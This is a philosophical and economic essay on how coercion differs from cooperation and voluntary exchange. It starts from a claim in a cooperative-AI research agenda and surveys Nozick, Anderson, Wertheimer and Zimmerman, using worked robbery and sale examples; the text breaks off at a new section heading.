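# Coercion, Cooperation and the Welfare Effects of Coercive Capability

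## The claim about coercion and cooperation, and the terms it uses

Coercion is getting something from another party by threats or force. Cooperation is joint action meant to improve the welfare of each party, where welfare means how well things go for a person. Both can lead to the same visible act, such as one person handing money to another, but most people judge them very differently. This is partly because they believe that cooperation leaves everyone who takes part better off, while coercion may not. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) states this belief in a few sentences that are precise enough to examine.

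Their paper is a research agenda in which Dafoe and his co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a field of study into how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. They devoted a chapter to what might go wrong. One of their worries is that the skills that help with cooperation also help with coercion. Someone who understands other people well can find a bargain that suits them, but can also find their weak points. Someone who can commit to a course of action can make both promises and threats believable. So research meant to produce better cooperators might also produce better coercers. Whether that is worrying depends on what is wrong with being good at coercion.

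Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as an actor's efforts "to get something from another through threats or the use of force". This definition includes failed attempts, whereas most theorists count only successful ones, according to Kiener's *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry on the philosophical debate. Dafoe and colleagues claim that cooperation "at least involves welfare improvements among the cooperative set", meaning those who cooperate, and that coercion cannot guarantee even that. They also claim that arbitrary improvements in the ability to coerce may undeservedly shift value towards whoever coerces best, in a way that exposes society to harms, threats and illegitimate force. They add that such improvements may lead people to use coercion more often.

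These claims are more cautious than they first appear. The one about cooperation covers only the people inside the arrangement. Bidders who collude in an auction cooperate and gain, but the seller loses, as the paper points out. This claim is still important, because the paper's wider hypothesis, that broad gains in cooperative competence do good on balance, starts from it. The claim about coercion is weaker still. It holds that coercion cannot guarantee a benefit to both sides, which leaves open that it sometimes provides one. Dafoe and colleagues mention a parent who physically restrains a child from running into the road.

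The claim about growing coercive ability needs the words "undeserved" and "illegitimate", although the paper puts them in brackets as if they were optional. Without them, the claim would apply to any tax office backed by a police force, since a tax office also moves value and exposes people to force. But using these words requires some account of who deserves what and which force is legitimate, and measuring gains and losses cannot provide one.

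### Having the ability and using it

The last of the three claims concerns coercive capability, which is the standing ability to threaten or use force effectively, whether or not its holder does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion describes a common understanding of coercion as the *use* of a certain kind of power, the kind that states and other forceful or violent agents possess. On that understanding, a well-armed neighbour who wants nothing from anyone has this power but does not coerce anyone.

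Threats make the line harder to see because they can work without visible violence. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling gives the classic treatment in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. He distinguishes taking something by brute force from using the power to hurt to make someone hand it over. Police officers can disable a man with blows, but to make him walk to jail they apply a hold that hurts until he comes along. Brute force has to be used to succeed, whereas the power to hurt works best when its holder keeps it in reserve, because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out.

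The amount of damage is therefore a poor guide to the amount of coercion. Denmark was almost unharmed in the Second World War by European standards, but Schelling points out that violence still made the Danes submit. Kidnapping is still a violent enterprise when the hostage is returned unharmed for a large ransom. In 1847 the American army outside Mexico City did not have to say what it could do to the city, because the Mexican government could infer this from the shelling that had forced Vera Cruz to submit.

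So growth in coercive capability might lead to more violence, more threats, or only better terms for the stronger side. It might also bring no benefit. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* presents a model in which greater military power emboldens coercers to make riskier demands, which fail more often. The "may" in the claim about growing coercive ability is therefore justified.

### Two ways of judging a change, and a sale

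*Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu 2007) defines a Pareto improvement as a change that leaves at least one person better off and no one worse off. Economists also use a looser test, which is whether a change raises total welfare, the sum of everyone's well-being. Every Pareto improvement raises total welfare, but a change can raise total welfare without being a Pareto improvement. For example, a change that raises one person's well-being by 10 and lowers another's by 1 increases the total by 9, but it leaves the second person worse off.

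Suppose a woman owns a tool worth 4 to her and 10 to a man who could make better use of it. He buys it for 7, so each of them gains 3. Nobody else is affected, so the sale is a Pareto improvement. It also raises total welfare by 6, on the simplifying assumption that one unit counts for the same amount of well-being whoever has it.

The price doesn't change that total. At a price of 5, she would gain 1 and he would gain 5, which again makes 6. The total gain comes from moving the tool to the person who values it more, and the price only determines how they split the gain. Any price between 4 and 10 leaves both of them better off, so they can haggle over which price to set.

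What each party can fall back on limits the haggling, and two terms for this are easily confused. The no-agreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In the sale, she would keep a tool worth 4 to her and he would keep his money. The outside option is the best a party can do by leaving the relationship. If another customer would pay 6, her outside option is worth 6, and she will not accept less from the first man, though the tool is still worth only 4 to her. If there is no other customer, leaving gets her the same result as failed bargaining, so the two terms describe the same situation.

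This kind of reasoning underlies what economists call the principle of free contract. As Basu states it, the government should not stop adults from voluntarily agreeing to a contract or exchange that harms no one outside it. He once applied the principle to a California court case. A lender had made a $500,000 business loan at 12% interest, and after the borrower defaulted, the borrower's lawyers discovered that state law capped such rates at 11%. The lender's lawyer asked Basu to write to the court, and Basu argued that two adults who agree on 12% presumably both expect to be better off.

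The whole inference depends on the word "voluntarily". Basu complains that economists have built so much on the principle but said very little about what makes a choice voluntary or coerced, leaving the subject to philosophers and lawyers. The gap is easy to overlook because nobody would think to ask whether the sale of the tool was voluntary.

### A robbery

Now suppose that a gunman stops a woman in the street and demands her wallet, which holds 6. If she refuses, he will shoot her in the leg, which she would count as a loss of 20. She believes him and hands over the wallet, and he goes away. The example leaves out her fright and what he spent on the gun. The table compares the possible outcomes with those of the sale, measuring each person's gain or loss relative to just before the two met.

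| Outcome | Owner or victim | Buyer or gunman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sale at a price of 7 | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| No robbery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Victim hands over the wallet | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Victim refuses and the gunman shoots | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Compared with a day on which the two never met, the handover moves 6 from her to him and creates nothing. It is not a Pareto improvement, because she loses. Compared with what would have happened had she refused, she is 14 better off than if he had shot her, and he is 6 better off than if he had left with nothing. By this second comparison the handover is a Pareto improvement, and its total gain of 20 is more than three times the gain from the sale.

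A comparison in which a robbery outperforms a sale is obviously flawed, and the result gets stranger as the threat grows. If the gunman threatens a harm worth 200 instead of 20, the victim's gain from complying rises from 14 to 194, though she hands over the same wallet. She has no reason to be glad that she met him, even if she is sincerely glad that she complied.

Coercion works because of this arithmetic. A coercer has to make the target better off complying, in Schelling's words, "when he takes the threatened penalty into account". Complying must therefore hurt the target less than the threatened harm would. A threatened harm of 5 would not make the victim hand over a wallet worth 6. The victim must also believe that compliance will spare her. If the gunman means to shoot in any case, she loses 26 by handing over the wallet and 20 by refusing, so she might as well refuse. And she must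 have no safe way to leave. If she could step unharmed onto a bus, her outside option would be to lose nothing, and she would have no reason to comply.

Schelling calls exploiting the power to hurt a form of bargaining, though a vicious one. Both sides have an interest in avoiding the harm, and without a shared interest of some kind they would have nothing to bargain over.

The two cases differ in the position of the no-agreement point. If the sale falls through, both parties are back where they started, so comparing the deal with its failure gives the same result as comparing it with the time before they met. In the gunman's case the two comparisons give different results, because he worsens the victim's no-agreement point and then takes money to spare her from it. Before he threatened her, she could refuse to give him money and lose nothing, but afterwards she loses 20 by refusing.

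Neither welfare test solves this problem on its own. A completed robbery leaves total welfare unchanged. If the gunman were destitute and the victim rich, the 6 might do him more good than her, and total welfare would rise. The robbery fails the Pareto test, but so does giving the wallet back, because that would make the gunman worse off.

Basu makes the same point with a harsher example, in which a society has two possible states, one without torture and one in which a man tortures another for pleasure. Neither state is a Pareto improvement on the other, because a move in either direction makes somebody worse off. Basu adds in a note that if the torturer wants only money, everyone could do at least as well without the torture, with the victim making the same concessions. That is true, and it is the same as the gunman's argument that a robbery without violence is better than one with it.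 But it has no bearing on whether the victim should have had to pay at all.

Anyone who objects to the robbery therefore has to say which comparison counts. Philosophers judge a proposal against a situation they call the baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes a family of theories in which a threat coerces the victim if it makes her worse off than she was before it. Those theories can describe her earlier position as what she expects to keep, what she wants to keep, or what she has a right to keep. These descriptions agree for a wallet on an ordinary street, but the choice among them becomes contentious in cases where they differ.

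This double comparison makes the whole subject difficult. It even affects Dafoe and colleagues' description of cooperative opportunities as situations in which agents may be able to achieve joint gains *or avoid joint losses*. Once the gunman has made his threat, he and his victim are in such a situation. If she refuses, she loses 14 more than if she hands over the wallet, and he goes without 6. Handing it over avoids both losses. No one would call that cooperation, but excluding it requires measuring gains relative to the parties' positions before the threat, and the description does not specify that starting point.

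## What counts as coercion

Everyone agrees that a gunman coerces a woman when he threatens her into handing over her wallet, but philosophers disagree about what makes this coercion. They therefore disagree about whether she is coerced if she refuses, or if someone locks her in a cell and leaves her no choice to make.

### The older view

For centuries few writers thought the word needed a definition. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, called coercion a kind of necessity that one agent imposes on another, so that the other cannot do otherwise. He tied it to the power to punish. In his view, the governor of a city has this power in full and can put people to death or maim them, while the head of a household has it imperfectly and can only strike blows that do no lasting harm. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that coercive power makes agreements hold. Whoever performs first under a contract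 has no assurance that the other side will follow, unless both fear someone able to punish a defaulter. Immanuel Kant thought that coercion hinders freedom, but that the law may use it to stop people from hindering the freedom of others.

All three were mainly interested in what rulers do, so they paid little attention to the victim's state of mind. Aquinas and Hobbes held that a person can act voluntarily out of fear, and Hobbes concluded that agreements extorted by fear are valid. John Stuart Mill later extended the word "coercion" to public opinion, arguing that losing one's living can be as effective as prison.

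This history comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry by the philosopher Scott Anderson, who defends a modern version of the view that coercion rests on force. He therefore has a reason to find the same view in his predecessors, though the passages he quotes do support his reading on force and punishment.

### Nozick's six conditions

In 1969 the American philosopher Robert Nozick published "Coercion", an essay that changed the study of the subject. He asked what must be true for one person to coerce another into *not* doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry simplifies his answer to six conditions, all of which must hold. In the robbery, the gunman wants to stop the woman from keeping her wallet.

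1. The coercer aims to keep the other person from choosing some action. The gunman wants the woman not to keep her wallet.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to her. He tells her to hand over the wallet or he will shoot.
3. According to this claim, he will respond to the action with a consequence that makes it less desirable to her than refraining. Keeping the wallet would now cost her 20, because of the wound, and giving it up costs her 6.
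4. She finds the claim credible. She believes that he would shoot.
5. She does not perform the action. She hands over the wallet.
6. Part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely. She gives up the wallet to avoid the bullet.

The last condition excludes victims who comply for some reason other than the threat. Kiener imagines a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money because she pities the robber.

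The simplified list leaves out some details that Nozick worked hard on. *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 handout for an ethics course, gives a fuller version with seven conditions, the extra one being that defying the threat would leave the victim worse off. Nozick added it to handle the case of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. You may well stop talking, since there would be no point in going on, but he has not coerced you, because continuing would not harm you.

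The fuller version also loosens the first condition. A gunman who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse might hope that she does, yet still intend to shoot her if she does. If she gives in, he has coerced her even though he hoped she would refuse. Nozick therefore requires only that the coercer choose the penalty partly because it makes refusing worse for the victim.

### A prisoner, a refusal and a quiet population

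Nozick's conditions describe a proposal and the response to it. But a man in a locked cell may have received no proposal, and he stays because he cannot open the door. Kiener calls this physical coercion, which works on the body by force, and distinguishes it from volitional coercion, which works through the victim's choice. Nozick studied only the volitional form, and most later philosophers followed him, with good reason. Someone dragged across a room does not act, so nobody needs to ask whether she consented to her act or deserves blame for it.

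The British philosopher J. R. Lucas had taken the opposite view in 1966, when he called imprisonment the paradigm form of coercion. He pointed out that prison would still stop a stubborn man from frustrating a court's decision even if nobody regarded it as a penalty. Actual prisons combine physical and volitional coercion, since both the walls and the punishment for trying to escape keep inmates inside. Similarly, an officer who orders a suspect to stand still will shackle him if he moves. Kiener adds that physical confinement can lead to volitional coercion, because inmates may feel unable to refuse anything the guards ask. Nozick's restriction may suit questions about blame, but an account of how coercers control people needs to include physical confinement.

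Suppose the woman refuses and the gunman shoots her. The fifth condition fails, so on Nozick's account he has only attempted to coerce her, although this outcome hurts her most. Defenders of this success condition can point out that a refusal leaves no coerced act to excuse, and that it may show the threat was too weak to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects that success may depend only on the victim's mood that day, while the coercer does the same thing either way. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond has suggested keeping "coercion" for the successes and using "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt. This clarifies the vocabulary but doesn't settle which of the two to count. If only successes counted, a government that met total defiance and shot everyone who defied it would have coerced nobody. Dafoe and colleagues avoid this result by defining coercion as an effort.

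Nozick's account also has trouble with a population that no longer considers resisting. Suppose a government crushed all protest a generation ago. A shopkeeper today does not protest, but no official has ever threatened her, and the idea never occurs to her. It is hard to identify an action the government has coerced her out of, or the reason for her inaction that the sixth condition requires. Nozick saw this difficulty. He asked, but did not answer, whether someone who coerces a person out of one act also coerces her out of every later act that depended on it, and whether it matters if she had ever planned those acts. *Coercion, Agents, and Ethics* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, criticises psychological theories of the kind he inspired for failing to recognise coercion that has become "regularized and pervasive".

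A defender of Nozick could reply that the shopkeeper does have the reason, since she would mention the police if anyone asked why she never protests. That is plausible for her but less so for her children, who may have grown up without learning that people protest.

### Coercion as enforcement

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) avoids these difficulties by starting from the coercer. Anderson calls Nozick's tradition the pressure approach, because it identifies coercion with the pressure that threats put on the victim's will. On his enforcement approach, coercers create or draw on a large difference in power and use it to restrict what others can do. His clearest examples are killing, injuring, shackling and confining people, which prevent them from doing almost anything. He also includes depriving someone of food, shelter or tools, and suggests in a note that a few financial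 institutions could gain similar power by shutting a person out of banking and credit. Threats are coercive when they draw on such power.

Having the power to coerce does not make someone a coercer. Anderson argues that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals if he gives her real assurance that he won't use his size against her. If he indicates that he might, his strength can affect everything that happens between them afterwards.

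Anderson's main argument concerns credibility, which Nozick treats as a matter of what the victim believes. Suppose Smith threatens to smash Jones's car unless Jones pays him $50. Anderson asks why Jones doesn't put the car in a garage, threaten Smith with something equally bad, or rely on the police. He also asks what Smith would gain by smashing the car after Jones refuses. If Jones has an easy way out, Smith's threat is not suited to coerce him, however frightening it sounds. If he has none, the usual explanation is that Smith is more powerful. On this account, the difference in power causes the pressure Jones feels, so a theory based only on that pressure leaves out the cause.

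A robber with a convincing toy gun seems to be a counterexample, because he coerces people without having such power. Anderson replies that the toy works only because real gunmen have shot people who refused. The bluffer relies on their reputation, and if too many robbers carried toys, victims would stop believing any of them. This explains how bluffing is possible, but Anderson thereby concedes that a particular coercer may need no power of his own. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, an earlier paper by Anderson, uses a toy to argue that Nozick's conditions on the coercer are not sufficient for coercion. A child with an obvious water pistol could meet all of them without coercing anyone.

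The two approaches agree about the ordinary robbery but classify many other cases differently.

| Case | Pressure approach | Enforcement approach |
|---|---|---|
| The woman hands over her wallet | Coercion | Coercion |
| She refuses and the gunman shoots | Usually only an attempt | Coercion |
| A man sits in a locked cell | Usually outside the theory | Coercion |
| A law against murder changes nobody's behaviour | Not coercion | Coercion |
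| A dry cleaner keeps a customer's laundry until she pays an unjust extra $10 | Often coercion | Probably not coercion |
| A blackmailer threatens to reveal an affair | Coercion | Doubtful |

The last two rows show what the enforcement approach leaves out. Revealing an affair does not normally disable anyone, and Anderson thinks such cases matter less because the victim created her own weakness. He takes a different view of a blackmailer who threatens to reveal someone's homosexuality or ancestry where exposure would endanger that person.

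Kidnapping is harder for Anderson to explain, because the kidnapper has power over the hostage and not over the person who pays the ransom. He argues that the kidnapper coerces a parent, who has a duty to protect the child, but not someone who pays merely out of affection. He wants to exclude cases like that of Toby, a rabbit whose owners threatened to cook him unless people who objected paid $50,000. It is reasonable to deny that Toby's owners coerced anyone, but the same rule implausibly implies that nobody coerces a man who ruins himself to ransom an old friend he has no duty to rescue.

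Anderson's approach is still the better starting point for discussing coercive capability, because a theory built around the victim's compliance cannot describe a well-armed neighbour who has not yet demanded anything. The example of Smith and Jones also shows that the capability is relative. If Jones buys a garage, Smith becomes less able to coerce him, even though Smith still has the sledgehammer.

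But Dafoe and colleagues were partly worried about people who are good at finding others' weak points. Blackmailers have this skill, which need not involve any power to disable. A measure of coercive capability based strictly on Anderson's definition would include guns and prisons but leave out much of this skill. The pressure approach includes it, because that approach covers anything the victim would give something up to avoid.

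### Taking, and making someone give

Anderson treats shackles and threats as two ways of doing the same thing, but Schelling separates them by distinguishing between taking something and making someone give it. A strong enough thief can take the woman's wallet even while she is unconscious. But if he wants the code for her bank card, she has to tell him, so he must make telling him seem better to her than staying silent. The same is true of labour, or of a government's surrender. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes, direct force is good at preventing people from acting but usually bad at making them do a specific thing.

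Many coercers could use either force or threats. A bouncer who can carry a customer out of a bar will first tell her to leave, because that is less work. Anderson notes that robbers, too, can often fall back on physical force if a threat fails. Such threats are easy to believe because carrying them out also gets the coercer what he wants. A man who needs a woman to tell him a code has no such fallback. If he kills her, he will never learn it, and hurting her helps him only if it persuades her that more pain will follow.

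Snatching a wallet is therefore coercion for Lucas and Anderson but not for Nozick. Dafoe and colleagues also count it as coercion. This is sensible for a claim about welfare, because losing the wallet makes the woman just as poor whichever method the thief uses.

A gunman who demands a woman's money coerces her by attaching a penalty to refusal. Persuasion and manipulation also make people give things up, but without such a penalty. A beggar who describes his hunger may persuade her to help him, but he leaves her free to walk on. A swindler who pretends to collect for a hospital manipulates her by giving her a false belief about where her money will go.

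A bluff combines the deception of the swindle with the coercion of the robbery. The robber with the toy gun coerces his victim because he deceives her about what he will do to her if she refuses. If he falsely warned her that another gunman was waiting round the corner, he would deceive her without coercing her. A successful bluff also shows that coercion is different from lack of freedom. According to the handout, the victim was free to refuse all along, since the bluffer could not carry out his threat.

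Some methods of influence are harder to classify. Kiener reports that researchers in El Paso fitted mirrors inside shopping carts to make customers more aware of their weight as they bought food. One philosopher has argued that this could become coercive, because shame places a psychological burden on obese shoppers. The suggestion deserves attention on the pressure approach, since shame is a kind of pressure, but it looks like a mistake on the enforcement approach, because the mirrors don't disable anyone and nobody has threatened to.

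### One concept, several or none

These disagreements might persist because the parties use the concept for different purposes. Berman (2002), in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, starts with a speaker who says he will do something unless the listener does as he asks. Berman distinguishes whether this proposal is coercive from whether the speaker has coerced a listener who gives in. He doubts that a single conception of coercion would have much moral significance.

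Kiener illustrates the point with a man who threatens to break your window unless you kill someone. The threat wrongs you, so it is coercion in the sense used to judge him. But a broken window is far too minor to excuse killing, so the threat is not coercion in the sense that would reduce your blame. The same threat might also be too weak to invalidate your consent to a contract, since you could refuse and demand compensation for the window. Berman thinks wrongful interference, reduced blame and invalid consent each need their own concept.

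The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan offers a simpler explanation, that a single set of conditions applies everywhere but more strictly in some contexts. This explains the window example well, since a threat to cut off your arm might excuse things that a threat to your window would not. It explains the role of success less well, and there Berman's case is stronger. A woman who refuses the gunman has done nothing that needs an excuse, yet he has still wronged her, and changing the severity of the threat would not remove that difference.

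Anderson accepts that different questions may call for different approaches, but he insists that the enforcement approach is more fundamental because it explains why pressure accounts work when they do. This answers the view that the concepts have nothing in common, though it does not show that one test could determine both who deserves blame and which contracts are valid.

Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, goes much further than Berman and argues that courts should stop using the concept altogether. He thinks it gives judges no useful guidance in any context, though he doesn't object to its meaning different things in different contexts. In one American case, a defendant claimed that a gang leader had threatened to have several of the defendant's relatives killed unless he robbed banks to repay a drug debt. Courts excuse such a defendant only if the threat of death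 or serious injury was immediate and there was no reasonable way to avoid it. Wright asks why a threat has to be immediate if it is certain to be carried out eventually, and why a threat to destroy someone's home could never excuse a trivial crime such as driving a car with marijuana in it.

Wright makes a similar argument about confessions. Judges look at the suspect's age, the length of the detention and whether the police let him sleep, and then ask whether this "overbore" his will. Wright would keep these factors but drop the question about the will. He thinks courts should ask directly whether they want to permit what the police did, given their concern for accurate confessions, personal dignity and civil liberty.

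Some of this is persuasive, but the philosophical analysis does help with one of Wright's problems. He complains that a defendant who was eager to commit the crime anyway could meet all the requirements for the defence. Nozick's sixth condition excludes that defendant, because it requires that avoiding the threatened harm be part of his reason for acting. It is also unclear that courts would gain much by avoiding the word "coercion". If a police officer obtained a true confession by threatening to break the suspect's arm, a court could not object that the confession was inaccurate. It would have to object on grounds of dignity or liberty, and to explain the objection it would have to describe coercion, by saying that the officer made the consequences of silence too severe for the suspect. Miotto (2021), in *Law and Coercion*, also finds the debate about law and coercion deeply confused, but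 responds by drawing clearer distinctions instead of abandoning the concept.

Wright is most convincing about cases where courts attribute a will to things that have none. In 1937 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress had coerced Alabama into a federal unemployment scheme, and concluded that the state had joined "of her unfettered will". Nobody can examine Alabama's will, but a court could ask the kind of questions that Anderson asks about Smith and Jones, such as how much money the state stood to lose by refusing and whether it had any other way to raise it.

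## How coercion differs from voluntary exchange

Most proposals can be worded as either an offer or a threat, including the one Congress made to Alabama. The man who wants the tool tells its owner, in effect, "I will pay you 7 if and only if you give me the tool." The gunman tells his victim, "I will spare your leg if and only if you give me your wallet." Both sentences have the form "I will do C if and only if you do A." The buyer could instead warn the owner that he will keep his 7 if she keeps her tool, and the gunman could offer his victim a safe walk home for 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

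Something outside the sentence therefore has to separate threats from offers. Every such proposal describes one outcome for agreeing and another for refusing. The entry's test compares whichever outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. The owner of the tool likes a failed sale less than a sale at 7, but a failed sale would leave her where she was, so the buyer makes an offer. The woman with the wallet would lose 20 by refusing, so the gunman makes a threat. He would still be threatening her if he also promised her a cheap watch for cooperating, a mixture philosophers call a "throffer".

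### Three baselines

Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. But people can expect something because they predict it or because they think they have a right to it, and he constructed a case in which these two senses give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behavior. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs an unpleasant task. The slave predicted a beating anyway, so by that baseline refusing leaves him no worse off and the owner has made an offer. That conclusion is hard to accept. By a moral baseline, the owner has made a threat, because it is wrong for anyone to beat the slave or own him.

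Judging a proposal against what was predicted to happen also gives odd results in ordinary trade. Suppose a baker has sold loaves for 3 for years and now asks 4. A customer who refuses goes without a loaf she expected to get for 3, so the price rise counts as a threat under this baseline. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt noticed this problem. Zimmerman (1981) responds in *Coercive Wage Offers* by asking what the recipient could have done for herself if the proposer had never approached her. A customer who refuses the baker's new price can still buy bread elsewhere, as she would have done if his shop had never existed, so the price is unattractive but not a threat.

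Subtraction is also ambiguous, because it could remove only the slave owner's latest proposal or everything he does to the slave. If only the proposal is removed, the beating still goes ahead, so the proposal looks like an offer. If everything he does is removed, there is no beating, and the proposal looks like a threat. Nozick faced a similar choice over criminal law. A warning of punishment is clearly a threat when compared with a world in which the state lets this one offender off. The comparison is much less clear with a world in which nobody punishes any crime, because the offender might be worse off there than in prison.

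The table applies the three baselines to both cases and to another of Nozick's, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 also demands that the addict do an unpleasant task. The baseline in the last column excludes everything the proposer does to the recipient, and we assume that the dealer did not cause the addiction.

| Proposal | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline | Subtraction baseline |
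|---|---|---|---|
| The owner will skip a beating if the slave does a task | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| The baker raises his price | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| The dealer adds a task to the usual price | Threat | Offer | Offer |

Nozick thought that the slave owner and the dealer both make threats, but none of the three baselines implies that both do. He suggested that when prediction and morality disagree, the recipient's preference should decide. The slave would rather have the treatment that morality requires, and the addict would rather have his usual deal. But the baker's customer would also prefer her usual deal, so this rule seems to make the baker's price a threat after all. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted preferences to decide every case, which makes the problem worse. Workers might prefer wages without work, and customers might prefer electricity without bills. On Gorr's account,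 an employer who threatens to dismiss an idle worker would be coercing him.

### Rights as the baseline

Many philosophers have concluded that the baseline must be a moral one. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, shows why with two cases. A private pharmacist charges $50 for medicine that a customer urgently needs, a reasonable price that the customer can easily afford. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense the medicine free, demands a $50 kickback for it. Both customers pay because they would otherwise go without medicine they need. Only the second could demand his money back on the ground that he was coerced, apparently because he already had a right to the medicine.

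Alan Wertheimer developed this idea into the most influential moralised account, meaning one that defines coercion partly in terms of right and wrong. His book *Coercion* (1987) draws on American legal reasoning about contracts, plea bargains and medical consent. His test has two parts:

1. The proposer indicates that, if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be. This usually means that he proposes to violate her rights.
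2. The recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The gunman's proposal passes both parts. Kiener illustrates the first with an employer who threatens to fire a worker. The threat is not wrongful if he demands that she do her job, but it is if he demands that she sleep with him. The second part excludes threats that are too minor for what they demand, like the threat to break your window unless you kill someone.

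Some cases show that "no reasonable choice" needs more explanation. Garnett imagines a customs official who threatens to seize one of a wealthy traveller's neckties, which would cost $110 to replace, unless he pays a $100 bribe. The traveller could easily refuse on principle, but he pays, and he seems entitled to have the money back. Kiener restates Wertheimer's condition as whether the victim is morally entitled to give in, which the traveller is. Kiener's version is better for deciding who should get their money back, while "no reasonable choice" is better for identifying people under serious pressure.

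### The circularity objection and the police officer

The common explanation that robbery is wrong because it is coercive is circular if "coercive" already means that somebody has made a wrongful proposal. Zimmerman develops this objection through a dispute about wages. Nozick had argued that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided that everyone whose decisions limited his options acted within their rights. Socialists and defenders of capitalism had long thought they were arguing about the worker's freedom. If Nozick were right, they would first have to settle what rights everyone has, and that would also settle whether the worker was coerced.

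Zimmerman also thinks a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of what the slave owner does. On that baseline, the owner coerces the slave because he breaks a prior duty not to beat him. That explanation leaves out how the owner uses the slave's fear as a means to his own ends and frustrates the slave's desire not to face such a choice at all.

A defender of Wertheimer can reply that many rights can be explained without mentioning coercion. The right not to be shot doesn't depend on a theory of threats, so we can say that the gunman's threat is wrong because shooting people is wrong, without circularity. Berman's account of wrongful coercion works this way. But the reply is less successful for wages and property, because people often defend property rights by saying that they protect everyone from coercion. Anyone who does so cannot also use property rights to define coercion without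 circularity. It may also sometimes be permissible to threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out, as some people think is true of a government that threatens nuclear retaliation.

Legitimate threats pose a different problem, as when a police officer shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" at a dangerous suspect. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moralised accounts regard this as an obvious case of coercion. On Wertheimer's test, the officer doesn't coerce the suspect because he proposes nothing wrongful. That is hard to believe, since the suspect drops his gun to avoid being shot.

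Some moralised accounts avoid this result by including threats to do what would *normally* wrong a person, even if it wouldn't in the circumstances. Shooting people normally wrongs them, so on these accounts the officer coerces the suspect. But Garnett argues that this lower standard is too weak to show that a contract is invalid. Suppose a landowner will let a man climb into her walled garden only if he signs a contract. Restricting where people can go also normally needs a justification, but she hasn't coerced him into signing in any sense that would invalidate the contract.

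Wertheimer's defenders can instead accept that the officer coerces the suspect in some ordinary sense, but deny that this sense matters morally. That is reasonable if the only questions are who did wrong and who deserves an excuse. But the suspect has not voluntarily exchanged his gun for his life, and anyone who wants to compare legitimate with illegitimate force needs a concept of coercion that includes both.

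### Employers, penicillin and stolen cars

Zimmerman's own account tries to do without moral judgements. He starts by measuring the pressure on the recipient, and says that a proposal coerces only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n.

Here u measures how good an outcome is for the recipient, A is what the proposer wants her to do, T is the consequence he threatens, and n is the least pressure that could count as coercion. In the robbery, complying lowers u by 6 and refusing lowers it by 20, so the difference is 14. If someone demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 white blazer, the difference is roughly $1. Zimmerman is unsure whether this would be coercion, and doubts that anyone can set n precisely.

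This formula cannot identify coercion by itself, because generous offers also create a large difference between accepting and refusing. If the buyer offered 21 for the tool, its owner would gain 17 by accepting, which is more than the robbery victim gains by complying. Zimmerman therefore needs a baseline, and he usually chooses the predicted one. He must then accept that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, but he argues that some genuine offers coerce people.

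Zimmerman's main example takes place on an island with two factories, where the jobs are much worse than those on the mainland. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man and abandons him on the beach, intending to offer him a job the next day. The owner of the other factory finds him first and offers him an equally bad job. The man would rather work for either of them than starve, so both make genuine offers, and Zimmerman allows that both exploit him. But only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevents him from taking a better job on the mainland. On this account, an offer is coercive when the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a feasible situation that she would strongly prefer. The slave owner's offer is coercive for the same reason, even if someone else enslaved the man, as long as the owner prevents him from freeing himself.

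The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry suggests that this may be a dispute about words, since the real coercion seems to lie in whatever keeps the man from a better position. That describes the case more clearly. The kidnapper uses force to make refusal terrible and then profits from it, much as the gunman does with a threat.

It is harder to say what counts as preventing something. Zimmerman is inclined to say that a man who secretly buys up all the penicillin and then charges the sick an outrageous price coerces them. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, he would only be exploiting them. An editor gave Zimmerman a harder pair of cases. In one, a thief steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it in exchange for a moderately unpleasant task. In the other, the driver stole the car years before, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes the same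 offer. Both drivers lose a situation they strongly prefer, so the non-moralised account seems to treat the two offers alike. Zimmerman says he has no definite intuition about the rightful owner, and would let the theory overrule intuition if necessary. It seems more plausible that taking back your own car isn't the kind of prevention that makes an offer coercive, but that conclusion depends on who owns the car.

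On Zimmerman's account, whether a wage offer is coercive depends on history and economics. Wage offers in eighteenth-century Europe were coercive if employers prevented workers from returning to villages where they would have been much better off, but not if workers had no better villages to return to and no other feasible alternative. Zimmerman doesn't try to settle which was true. He also notes that in a perfectly competitive market, removing one employer's offer would leave a worker with the same choice, because all the other employers pay the same wage. A coercion claim would have to compare her position with a world in which no employer made such offers.

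### Offers that someone cannot afford to refuse

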